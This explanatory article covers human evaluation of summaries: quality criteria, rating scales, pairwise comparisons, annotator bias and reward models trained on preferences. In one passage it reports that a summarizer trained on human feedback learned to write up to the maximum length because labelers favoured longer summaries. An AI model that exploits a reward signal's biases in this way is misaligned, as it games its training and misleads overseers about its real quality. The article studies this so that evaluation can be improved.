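# Human evaluation of summaries and the gap between crowdworkers and experts

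## What it means to judge a summary, and who does the judging

In human evaluation of summaries, people judge how well a short text conveys a longer one. Researchers use these judgments to compare automatic summarization systems and to check whether cheaper automatic scores can be trusted. The people judging, called annotators, may rate a summary on a numbered scale, choose the better of two, or mark which pieces of content a summary conveys. Some annotators are experts with relevant training. Many are crowdworkers, who earn a small fee per task through an open online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Since 2010, several studies have found that the two groups often judge the same summaries differently. This difference became more important in practice in 2019 and 2020, when researchers began training language models on such judgments.

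Suppose a news item reads: "The town council voted on Tuesday to close Eastfield swimming pool. Engineers had found cracks in the roof, and repairs would cost two million pounds. The pool opened in 1974, and generations of local children learned to swim there." One summary reads: "Eastfield swimming pool opened in 1974, and generations of local children learned to swim there." Another reads: "Council pool close vote Tuesday, roof has the cracks, repairing is two million pounds cost." The first is in good English but omits the closure, while the second reports the closure and the reasons for it in broken English. To say which is better, an annotator must first decide whether content or readability matters more, so two careful annotators can disagree without either making a mistake.

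*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, includes a real comparison that is just as awkward, between two summaries of a Reddit post. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and is also having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A mentions both the dresses and the bridal party, but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. Summary B mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the situation. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this pair by hand from ten with split votes, so it illustrates the conflict but doesn't show how common it is.

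### The qualities people judge

Many of the terms for the criteria used to judge summaries come from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran from 2001 to 2007. NIST gave every participating group the same news articles, collected the summaries their systems produced, and had its own assessors judge them. *DUC in context*, a 2007 review of the series, reports that participation grew from 15 research groups to more than three dozen by the sixth year. In 2008 the work moved to the summarization track of NIST's Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task*, by Dang and Owczarzak, describes as a direct continuation of DUC. Groups submitted 71 sets of summaries that year.

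Evaluators can first ask whether a summary conveys what matters in the source. Stiennon and colleagues call this coverage, meaning how much of the important information the summary includes. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a large comparison of summarization systems and scores, uses relevance, which also requires the summary to leave out unimportant material. Adding a sentence to a summary can therefore increase its coverage while reducing its relevance.

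Neither definition settles what counts as important. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, in *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), had five people summarize each of 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. On average, only 0.6 of an article's roughly 17 sentences were highlighted by three or more people. When the summary had to answer three supplied questions, the figure rose to 1.4, which is still low. Importance depends on what a reader wants to know, which most protocols do not specify.

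A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. Even a fluent summary can be unfaithful. In an example from Kryściński and colleagues, a system's summary wrongly said that Brady Olson, a teacher who tackled a student gunman, had opened fire. They checked 200 machine-written summaries by hand and found factual errors in 60.

Coherence and fluency concern the writing. Fabbri and colleagues define fluency as the quality of individual sentences (grammar, capitalization, missing words) and coherence as the quality of the summary as a whole, whose sentences should build on one another. A set of faultless sentences in random order is fluent but incoherent. Conciseness is the absence of repetition and padding, and it conflicts with coverage whenever there is a length limit.

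The labels vary from study to study. Dang's *Overview of DUC 2006* sets out the criteria that NIST's assessors used that year.

| Quality | Dang | Fabbri and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage or relevance | content responsiveness (how far the summary answers a stated question) | relevance | coverage |
| Faithfulness | no separate score | consistency | accuracy |
| Coherence | focus; referential clarity; structure and coherence | coherence | coherence |
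| Fluency | grammaticality | fluency | part of coherence |
| Conciseness | non-redundancy | part of relevance | no separate score |

The gap in the DUC column is probably there because most systems of the time copied sentences from the articles, and copied sentences seldom state something false. The two later studies both score "coherence", but only one of them counts grammatical errors under that name. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, blame such differences for some of the field's contradictory conclusions.

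In the DUC 2006 results, a system's rank could depend heavily on the criterion. NIST entered a lead baseline, a program that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article, up to 250 words. Among 35 automatic systems, it ranked first for structure and coherence, with 4.22 out of 5 against 3.28 for the runner-up, but 34th for content. When the same assessors gave an overall score covering both content and readability, it ranked 28th.

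### The choices every protocol makes

Choosing a criterion leaves several other decisions open, the first of which is what the annotator reads. An annotator who has the source can check facts and notice omissions, but must take the time to read it. A quicker method replaces the source with one or more reference summaries, written by people, and asks how well the new summary matches them. The annotator then measures how close the summary is to someone else's choice of what to include, and people's choices differ a great deal. Harman and Over, in *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (2004), compared pairs of 50-word references for the same sets of articles. On average, about 15 percent of the distinct words in a pair appeared in both summaries. For a set of articles on military air crashes, one writer made general remarks about how often crashes happen and how the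 press covers them, while the other listed the aircraft by type and year.

An annotator may also judge a summary without seeing the source or a reference, which is enough for fluency but not for faithfulness. As a preliminary step, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators write down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the source post, because someone who already knows the story tends to miss ambiguity in a summary.

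The protocol also specifies what the annotator records, whether a score, a choice or a list of content found, and how many people judge each item. That number varies widely. At DUC 2006, a single assessor judged every summary for a given topic. This is fair to the systems, because a severe assessor is severe to all of them, but it doesn't show whether a second assessor would have agreed. Fabbri and colleagues had five crowdworkers and three experts score each summary, which produced 12,800 sets of scores for 16 systems and 100 articles. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per pair of summaries and spent their budget on more pairs.

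How many judgments are enough depends on what they are for. Someone may want to know which of several systems is best, or whether one particular summary is good. Suppose J systems each summarize N source texts, and let z(i, j) be the score that annotators give to system j's summary of text i. A system-level judgment averages over the texts:

score of system j = [z(1, j) + z(2, j) + … + z(N, j)] / N

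A system-level comparison of two groups of annotators correlates the first group's J averages with the second group's. A summary-level comparison correlates the two groups' scores for the J summaries of each text, then averages the resulting N correlations. Dai and colleagues define these correlations for checking automatic scores against human ones, but the definitions work equally well for comparing two groups of people.

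Annotators can disagree widely about individual summaries and still largely agree about how systems compare. For DUC 2002, three extra assessors scored the same summaries against the same references. Harman and Over report that the highest and lowest of the three scores for a 50-word summary were 48 percent apart on average. But these differences largely cancelled out across each system's summaries. The systems' typical scores from any two assessors correlated at between 0.72 and 0.84, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

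Differences between annotators average out only if they don't depend on which system wrote the summary. Harman and Over tested for such dependence and found little of it among NIST's assessors. If a whole group of annotators prefers one kind of summary, averaging more of their judgments will make the group's ranking more stable, but the ranking will still reflect that preference.

### Who judges, and at what cost

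The obvious way to evaluate summaries is to have a qualified person read all the source documents and summaries. In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) estimated how long this takes. Reading or skimming the ten source documents for a topic takes about 25 minutes, and each 100-word summary takes another 5. Comparing two systems therefore takes 35 minutes per topic. For 30 topics, which they considered the minimum for a robust estimate, one annotator needs 17.5 hours, including 12.5 hours to read the sources. That still doesn't provide a second opinion.

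Crowdwork looked cheap by comparison. Gillick and Liu paid crowdworkers seven cents per summary. Collecting two judgments on each summary by eight systems for 44 topics cost $55, including Amazon's commission. Based on their own estimate, the same job would take about 95 hours if the judges read the sources in full. But the saving came partly from the shorter task, since the crowdworkers saw two reference summaries and no sources. Their scores did not reproduce the experts' ranking of the systems.

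Crowdwork does not have to be poorly paid. Fabbri and colleagues set their rates to average $12 an hour. Crowdwork is also attractive because it is fast. Dai and colleagues cite a project by Gao and Wan in which crowdworkers delivered 7,000 annotations in a day, while three students needed about ten days for 4,200. However, the crowdworkers' average scores for 14 systems were so close together that Gao and Wan did not believe them.

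"Expert" covers several kinds of people. NIST's judges in 2001 were retired information analysts, who had also chosen the articles and written the references. Fabbri and colleagues' three experts had written about summarization, two in academic papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Neither group necessarily resembles the people who will use the summaries. Dai and colleagues object that guidelines written by and for language researchers sort errors into linguistic categories that may mean little to a reader, and they want the real writers and readers of summaries more involved. Notes on a medical consultation, for example, may be comprehensible to a clinician but not to the patient, and an expert in summarization is a poor judge of whether either would understand them.

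Companies began hiring another kind of annotator, the labeler, to produce judgments for training models. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through outside vendors for its 2020 project and paid them by the hour. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush that comes with payment per item. It also keeps the same people on the job long enough for researchers to train them.

### From checking scores to training models

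Even cheap annotators are too slow for a researcher who wants to test a system every day. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) estimated that a simple manual evaluation on the scale of DUC would take over 3,000 hours of work, and offered a program instead. ROUGE counts the word sequences that a summary shares with its references. In the basic version, the score is the fraction of the references' sequences of a given length that also appear in the summary. This can be crude. In Lin's own example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the summaries "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" receive the same score on two-word sequences because each shares only "the gunman" with it.

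A high ROUGE score doesn't guarantee a good summary, so Lin compared ROUGE with human judgments from DUC. For 100-word summaries of single articles from DUC 2002, systems' average ROUGE scores on one- and two-word sequences correlated with the assessors' content scores at 0.98 or above. For 100-word summaries of sets of articles from DUC 2001, scored against a single reference, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.55.

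Kryściński and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2019 with 13 newer systems and ratings by ordinary English speakers. Across all 13 systems, the correlation between ROUGE and the ratings never exceeded 0.08 for individual summaries, and was about 0.3 for rankings of systems, on a different measure. For the systems that only copied passages from the article, the two figures were higher, reaching at most 0.17 and 0.49. ROUGE may well have stopped working for modern summaries, but the ratings could also have been poor, and the correlation alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

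A reward model depends on those judgments more directly. It takes a source text and a summary and returns a number, intended to be higher for summaries that people prefer. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already summarize, gave it a new final layer that outputs this number, and trained it on labelers' choices between pairs of summaries. They then used the number as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step so that its outputs earn more reward. Bad human judgments change what a reward model's score measures, whereas ROUGE is a fixed formula, so bad judgments can only mislead researchers about how far to trust it.

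The quality of annotation came to matter more once summarizers were trained on the labels. A mistaken evaluation misleads its readers, but it doesn't change the systems, and a better study can correct it. A summarizer trained on mistaken labels learns to write the kind of summary that was rated highly. In OpenAI's previous project, labelers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average, and this showed in the quality of the trained models. In the 2020 project, labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the maximum length allowed. Annotators preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time, or 65 percent after a correction for length.

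## Rating summaries on a numbered scale

The most common way to evaluate a summary is to give it a Likert rating, which is a score on a short numbered scale such as 1 to 5. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed papers from the main computational linguistics venues between 2017 and 2019. Of the 58 that introduced a summarization system and had people compare it with others, 32 used Likert ratings and 10 used pairwise comparison.

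### From instructions to an average

NIST's procedure for DUC 2006 is an early example. Each topic came with a request for information, such as one for theories about the causes and effects of global warming and the arguments against them. Systems had to answer in up to 250 words, using 25 news articles. An assessor who had already written a summary of the same articles then read every system's answer.

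The assessor first gave five scores for the writing, each with its own written definition. The definition of non-redundancy, for instance, warned against repeating a name like "Bill Clinton" where "he" would do. The scale was 1 (very poor), 2 (poor), 3 (barely acceptable), 4 (good) and 5 (very good). The assessor then scored the content on the same scale, ignoring bad writing unless it obscured the information. Assessors gave overall scores only after finishing all their topics. They couldn't see their earlier scores, and NIST asked them for a "gut" reaction. Many of them asked themselves how much they would pay for the summary.

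Dang averaged each system's scores over the 50 topics. The best system got 3.08 for content and 2.84 overall, so its typical summary was roughly "barely acceptable".

According to Dang (2007), NIST left out the overall score in 2007. It brought the score back at TAC 2008 in a simpler scheme, for which Dang and Owczarzak list only two rating questions. Raters scored each summary's readability, regardless of content, and its overall responsiveness, which covered both how well it met the request for information and how well it was written. Systems averaged 2.17 for overall responsiveness, and human writers averaged 4.62.

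### Describing the points on the scale

Annotators given only a label such as "good" must each decide what counts as good. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) instead gave their labelers a rubric that describes three points on a 7-point scale.

| Quality | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | impossible to understand | mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a little hard to follow | perfectly clear |
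| Accuracy | completely wrong or invented | at least one substantial claim that the post doesn't support | nothing false or misleading |
| Coverage | nothing relevant to the post | at least one important piece of information missing | all the important information |
| Overall quality | terrible | acceptable, with a lot of room for improvement | excellent |

Of the two summaries of the Eastfield swimming pool story, the fluent one that omits the closure would get 7 for coherence and accuracy but no more than 4 for coverage. The one in broken English would get about 4 for coherence and close to 7 for accuracy and coverage. These scores show what is wrong with each summary, but the labeler still has to weigh one fault against the other to rate overall quality.

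The researchers added a rule that any unsupported claim, however small, limits the accuracy score to 5. A summary with no such claim deserves a 7, so the purpose of a 6 is unclear, and the instructions referred puzzled labelers to a list of common questions. Labelers also received sample summaries with the researchers' scores and explanations. For news articles, the researchers told them to put less weight on smooth prose because the reference summaries were originally bullet points.

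### Where the numbers mislead

Some annotators are more severe than others. Gillick and Liu found that individual assessors' average scores at TAC 2009 ranged from 3.0 to 6.1 on a 10-point scale. The assessors scored different topics, so part of that range may reflect harder topics.

An annotator's general impression of a summary can also influence their scores for its separate qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. To limit this, NIST had its assessors give the overall score last, from a fresh reading. Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, asked for it first, so that the details wouldn't affect it, and put each quality on its own page with a definition and an example. The guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) tell annotators not to let one score influence another.

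A halo effect is hard to detect because a good system may really be good at several things. But in DUC 2006, one system came last for grammaticality, with 1.38, and had one of the highest scores for non-redundancy, with 4.50. NIST's assessors could evidently dislike a summary and still give it credit for avoiding repetition. Gillick and Liu suspected that their crowdworkers were worse at judging content and readability separately.

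Scores also tend to bunch near the top when most summaries have little wrong with them. In 2006, the 35 systems' averages for non-redundancy all fell between 3.76 and 4.66, and the leader was statistically indistinguishable from 24 others. For structure and coherence, where the averages ran from 1.16 to 4.22, the leader was clearly ahead of every other system. *CHI* (2026) reports that 81.6 percent of the summaries in SummEval have the maximum score for consistency. The scale can't record any improvement on those summaries.

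Averaging also treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose every summary by one system gets 4 for accuracy on the OpenAI rubric, while half of another system's summaries get 1 and half get 7. Both systems average 4, but the first makes a substantial error every time, and the second is either faultless or completely wrong. Whether they are equally good depends on how much worse a wholly invented summary is than one with a single serious error, and the scores don't measure that. Dang acknowledged that the DUC scores were only ordered categories, and compared the usual analysis of averages with one based on ranks. The results were similar, so assuming equal steps did little harm in that evaluation, although the usual analysis found a slightly larger number of significant differences.

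Finally, an annotator's standards may drift. A mediocre summary can look good after ten bad ones. Statistical models of ratings usually treat an annotator's severity as fixed, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out, even though earlier items can affect later scores. Showing the summaries in random order at least spreads the drift across systems. Stiennon and colleagues monitored drift in their pairwise comparisons by including, in most batches, comparisons between a summary from one of their early models and a human-written one. The share of labelers preferring each stayed about the same throughout the project.

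### Separating the judge from the system

Differences in judges' severity can reverse a result. Suppose two judges score systems A and B out of 10. The severe judge gives A 4 and B 5, and the generous judge gives A 8 and B 9, so both prefer B by one point. Now suppose each system summarizes four equally easy topics, and each summary gets one score. If the severe judge happens to score one of A's summaries and three of B's, and the generous judge scores the rest, A averages 7 and B averages 6.

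A = (4 + 8 + 8 + 8) / 4 = 7

B = (5 + 5 + 5 + 9) / 4 = 6

A wins, but only because the generous judge scored more of its summaries. Gillick and Liu faced this problem with their crowdworkers, who had not all scored the same systems, and dealt with it by fitting a linear model:

score = constant + judge + topic + system + error

The model gives each judge a number for generosity, each topic a number for how well its summaries tend to score, and each system a number for quality. The error is whatever remains, and fitting the model minimizes the total squared error. In the example, the constant is 6.5, the judges are −2 and +2, the systems are −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, and the topics are all zero. These numbers reproduce every score exactly. For instance, Judge 2's score for A is 6.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 8. The model puts B one point ahead of A, and both judges also rated B one point higher.

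Correcting for a judge's severity only works if the judges score some of the same systems. If judge 1 had scored only A and judge 2 only B, the averages would be 4 and 9, and it would be impossible to tell whether B was better or judge 2 was more lenient. The correction is also rough when each judge scores only a few summaries, as in Gillick and Liu's study, where crowdworkers scored just over five each on average.

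A balanced design avoids the problem from the start by having each judge score every system equally often. If each judge scores two of A's summaries and two of B's, A averages 6 and B averages 7. NIST achieved this balance by giving all the summaries on a topic to one assessor, although low scores for a topic could then mean either a hard topic or a harsh assessor.

The linear model still treats the steps on the scale as equal. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use a model without that assumption, the many-facet Rasch model, to analyze SummEval's ratings. It predicts how likely a judge is to give a score of c + 1 rather than c:

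log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality of the summary − severity of the judge − severity of the dimension − threshold for that step

A dimension is a quality such as coherence, and it is "severe" if high scores on it are hard to get. Each step up the scale has its own threshold, which the model estimates from the ratings. Suppose the first three terms come to 1. If the threshold between 1 and 2 is −1, the odds of a 2 over a 1 are e², or about 7 to 1. If the threshold between 4 and 5 is 2, the odds of a 5 over a 4 are e⁻¹, or about 1 to 3. The model thus accounts for this judge's reluctance to give 5s. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) propose models of this family for correcting the human labels used in AI work in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*.

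### How many annotators a study needs

Correcting for how harshly each annotator scores doesn't help when annotators differ in taste. If one annotator likes a system's terse style and another dislikes it, the result depends on which of them the researchers recruited. Steen and Markert measured how much this can distort a study.

In two studies, native English speakers recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific rated summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had five summaries, four by different systems and one human-written reference. Annotators in one study rated coherence from 1 to 7, and those in the other rated repetition, with 7 meaning none. The articles were divided into 20 blocks of five. Three annotators scored all 25 summaries in each block, and nobody worked on more than one block, so each study had 60 annotators and 1,500 scores.

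BART, a neural language model, averaged 5.25 for coherence, well above the reference summaries' 4.33. For repetition, the references averaged 6.14 and BART 5.85, which was not a significant difference. Annotators often disagreed about individual summaries. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was only 0.22 for coherence and 0.27 for repetition. The system averages were much steadier, as at DUC 2002. When Steen and Markert repeatedly split the data into halves with no annotators or articles in common, the two halves' system scores correlated at 0.96 for coherence and 0.95 for repetition. But a high correlation is easier to reach with only five sets of summaries to rank than with 20 similar ones.

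Other annotators ranked the five summaries of each article from best to worst instead. This raised alpha to 0.43 for coherence but lowered it to 0.18 for repetition. Most repetition ratings had been 7s, and the ranking task didn't allow ties, so annotators had to order summaries that were equally free of repetition. Ratings have an advantage over rankings when many of the summaries have no faults in the quality being judged.

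Steen and Markert then used their data to simulate annotators who differed both in severity and in which systems they liked. They set the systems' true quality to be equal, so any significant difference would be a false alarm. A test at the usual 5 percent level should give a false alarm in 5 percent of trials. With three annotators judging all 100 articles, standard tests gave one in about 40 percent. The tests treat a system's 300 scores as independent, although they reflect the tastes of only three people. With 60 annotators, the false alarm rate was only about 3 percentage points too high.

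One remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much annotators vary in severity and in their preferences among systems. Its estimates are less certain when there are few annotators. Another is to average the scores within each block and treat each block as a single observation. Both remedies require enough annotators, because a study with only a few is likely to miss real differences. Readers of published work often can't check whether there were enough. In 58 of the 95 human evaluations in the survey, the authors didn't report the total number of annotators, and in 47 they reported no significance test.

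In the simulations, Steen and Markert also got more reliable system comparisons from the same number of scores by giving each annotator different articles, instead of following the common practice of collecting several scores for every summary. Their 60 annotators could have covered 300 articles once instead of 100 articles three times. Each annotator still scores every system's summary of an article, so the comparison stays fair. This design suits comparisons between systems but not judgments of particular summaries.

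### When to ask for several scores

A single overall score hides how the annotator weighed different qualities. In DUC 2006, one system's summary about global warming got 3 for content and 5 overall, apparently because it read well. Dang used regression to estimate how each assessor's six separate scores contributed to their overall scores. For one assessor, an extra point for content went with an extra 0.73 overall, while structure and coherence made almost no difference. For another, an extra point went with only 0.20 more overall if it was for content, and 0.53 more if it was for structure and coherence. Averaging these assessors' overall scores mixes two standards. With separate scores, readers can apply their own weights, and developers can see what needs fixing.

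Separate scores, however, miss any quality that isn't on the list. Iskender and colleagues first had crowdworkers rate summaries of a German customer service forum for overall quality and five aspects of the writing. Some workers commented that they had rated a summary lower overall than on any single aspect because it was uninformative, so the researchers added three questions about usefulness and informativeness. An overall score reflects qualities missing from the list. It is also the more direct measure of which system readers would prefer, when the annotators resemble those readers.

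An extra score also adds little if it hardly varies or closely tracks another score. All the models that Stiennon and colleagues tested scored highly for coherence, and their coverage scores closely tracked overall quality. At TAC 2008, systems' overall responsiveness correlated at 0.95 with a separate measure of content and at 0.76 with readability.

Each extra question takes time. In Iskender and colleagues' first version, crowdworkers gave six scores to each of two summaries in an average of 356 seconds. In the later version, they gave nine scores to one summary, consulting the forum posts for three of them, in 250 seconds. Both took a little under 30 seconds per score. In the later version, 24 crowdworkers scored each of 50 summaries at €1.20 per task, which cost €1,440 in total and took about 83 hours of work.

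## Choosing the better of two summaries

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads two summaries of the same source and says which is better. The annotator doesn't have to decide what a 5 means, and how harshly they grade doesn't affect the choice because it applies equally to both summaries, but their taste still does. Reward models are now usually trained on comparisons, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as common practice.

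### Setting up a comparison

Researchers first choose which summaries to pair. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from human writers and successive versions of their models, without a systematic plan, and collected 64,832 comparisons. The choice of pairs affects how hard the summaries are to compare. The researchers agreed with each other on about 80 percent of comparisons between an early model's summary and a human-written one, but on only about 65 percent when one of their later models had written both.

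The two summaries should appear in random order, so that a habit of choosing the first one doesn't favor either system. Annotators also need to know what to do when they see no difference. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, gave people comparing translations a "no preference" option. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, removed that option for people comparing chatbot responses, to make them look harder for small differences. Forcing a choice adds information if there is a small difference to find, but otherwise the choice is random.

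In many studies, annotators also rate how strong their preference is. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers used a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. Wang and colleagues' annotators could mark either summary as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other.

Several annotators can vote on the same pair. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers individually agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority vote of three labelers agreed 77 percent of the time. If each labeler had an independent 72 percent chance of agreeing on every pair, the majority would have agreed about 81 percent of the time. Voting helps less when some pairs are hard for everyone or when labelers share a bias.

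### Ranking several summaries at once

Comparing every possible pair soon takes a lot of work as the number of summaries grows. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) gives the number of comparisons for n texts and m annotators as m × n(n − 1)/2. For the 16 systems in SummEval, each annotator would make 120 comparisons per article.

An annotator who ranks k summaries from best to worst implies k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so a ranking of five yields ten. These are less informative than ten separate comparisons, because one misplaced summary can affect several of them. A ranking also can't be circular, so it hides inconsistencies that separate comparisons might have exposed. Steen and Markert found that, for coherence, ranking five summaries gave reliable system scores in less annotator time than rating them. For repetition, ranking was less efficient at first but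 caught up as they added annotations.

In best-worst scaling, the annotator sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst instead of ranking them all. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. Those two choices order five of the six pairs, all except B and C. Each item appears in several sets, and its score is the share of times annotators chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. A summary that appears in eight sets and is chosen as best in five and worst in one scores 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1.

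*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) provides the best-known evidence for this method. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, either by rating them on a 9-point scale or by choosing the most positive and most negative of four (best-worst scaling). Each method used about 64,000 annotations. The rankings from two random halves of the annotations correlated at 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with only 30 percent as many annotations. The advantage was much larger for difficult items such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

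However, Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted a judgment about four terms as one annotation, the same as a rating of one term, and did not measure the difference in effort. That difference probably matters more for summaries, because an annotator has to read four summaries and keep them all in mind.

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, compared best-worst scaling with 5-point ratings on summaries by four systems. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, system scores from two halves of the data correlated at 0.88 for best-worst scaling and only 0.46 for ratings. On XSum, a collection of articles with one-sentence summaries, the correlations were 0.90 for best-worst scaling and 0.93 for ratings. With only four systems, a change in one score can change these correlations a lot.

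Tang and colleagues suggest that best-worst scaling did better on the CNN and Daily Mail articles because most summaries of those articles were rated 4 or 5, and best-worst scaling forced annotators to choose between them. This is compatible with Steen and Markert's opposite result for repetition if the CNN and Daily Mail summaries had small but real differences in accuracy for annotators to find.

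### Turning choices into scores

Comparisons produce wins and losses, which researchers usually convert into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Suppose annotators prefer summary A to summary B 73 percent of the time. The odds in A's favor are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log odds add up like distances along a line. Each summary can therefore have a position on that line, its score s:

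log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = s(A) − s(B)

The two probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the first gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, often written σ(s(A) − s(B)). It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as s(A) − s(B) grows.

If A beats B 73 percent of the time, the gap between them is log 2.7, or about 1.0. If B also beats a third summary, C, 73 percent of the time, then A is 2.0 ahead of C. The odds that A beats C are then e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the model predicts that A will win 88 percent of the time. Researchers can check this prediction by having annotators compare A and C directly.

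Researchers fit the model by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. If a summary wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so researchers need more data or a penalty on extreme scores to get a finite answer.

### From scores to a reward model

The Bradley-Terry model assigns scores only to summaries that people have compared. A reward model has to score new ones, so a neural network takes the place of the list of scores. Let r(x, y) be its output for post x and summary y. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs to minimize

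loss = −average of log σ(r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, since σ(…) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. The loss for a pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the model scores the preferred summary 1.0 higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the preferred summary scores 1.0 lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

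If 100 labelers compared the same pair and split 73 to 27, the loss on that pair would be lowest at a gap of 1.0. Most pairs had only one label, so the network had to estimate how one-sided a preference was from labels on similar pairs. The formula also gives a hesitant choice the same weight as a confident one.

Both summaries in a pair describe the same post. Adding 5 to the score of every summary of one post would leave the loss unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't determine whether a summary of one post is better than a summary of another.

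### Choices that one score can't explain

Gillick and Liu began with head-to-head comparisons and abandoned them, partly because crowdworkers gave circular preferences. A single worker would prefer summary y to summary x and summary z to summary y, but summary x to summary z, which is impossible to reproduce by giving each summary a score.

If choices are partly random, we should expect some circles, in which an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When an annotator judges each pair once, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a circle about 13 percent of the time if A, B and C are spaced 1.0 apart, and 25 percent of the time if they are equally good. Gillick and Liu reported "many" violations but gave no count, so their workers may have been inconsistent or may have found the summaries hard to tell apart.

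A circle that persists over many judgments is a bigger problem, and it can arise even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator cares most about coverage and ranks the summaries A, B, C. A second cares most about accuracy and ranks them B, C, A, and a third cares most about style and ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The model can only give all three summaries the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

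The order of presentation can also affect choices. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. The second may have been fresher in their minds, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. When the same annotators rated each response individually, they also favored the second, by 39.3 to 33.9 percent, but they could see both responses while rating, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right.

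Presenting each pair in both orders is a better test for position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, found that the models chose the first response in both orders in 15.0 percent of comparisons, and the second in both orders in 4.2 percent. Randomizing the order keeps this bias from favoring one system, but the affected choices still add noise.

A choice also doesn't record the labeler's reason. When four of seven labelers preferred the less accurate summary of the wedding-dress post, the reward model's training data recorded that this summary was better, but not that it was better despite a false statement. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019) calls pairwise comparison quite subjective because evaluators give only a single overall judgment.

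Wang and colleagues had annotators write down their reasons, which helps anyone inspecting the data but didn't improve the reward model. A model trained to write a justification before choosing was right 88.1 percent of the time on RewardBench, a test made up of pairs with a known better response. A version trained only to name the better response scored 90.0 percent.

### How much of a preference is about length

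A longer summary can include more, so annotators may prefer it for its content or because it looks thorough. Stiennon and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their models still learned to write longer summaries than people did within that range.

To estimate the effect, they fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It had two inputs, the identity of the model or person that wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths:

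log odds that A wins = a(A) − a(B) + b × log(length of A / length of B)

Here a is a score for each source of summaries, and b measures how strongly choices follow length. This is the Bradley-Terry model with an added term for length. When the lengths are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is 0 and the last term disappears. The remaining terms give an estimate of how often labelers would prefer A if both summaries were equally long. With this correction, the larger model trained on human feedback beat human-written summaries about 65 percent of the time instead of 70. Length also explained about a third of its advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

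The adjustment could remove too much, since a longer summary may be better partly because it contains more information. It also assumes that length has the same effect for every source of summaries. The team's ratings of news summaries give some reason to doubt this. An extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.14 points out of 7 for human-written summaries, but 1.28 points for summaries from the smaller model trained on human feedback.

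Length can also affect scores when labelers rate each summary separately. Labelers gave the first three sentences of news articles an average of 6.23 for overall quality and the reference summaries 5.54, but the article sentences were 50 percent longer. Adjusting their score to the references' length lowered it to 5.68, which removed most of the difference.

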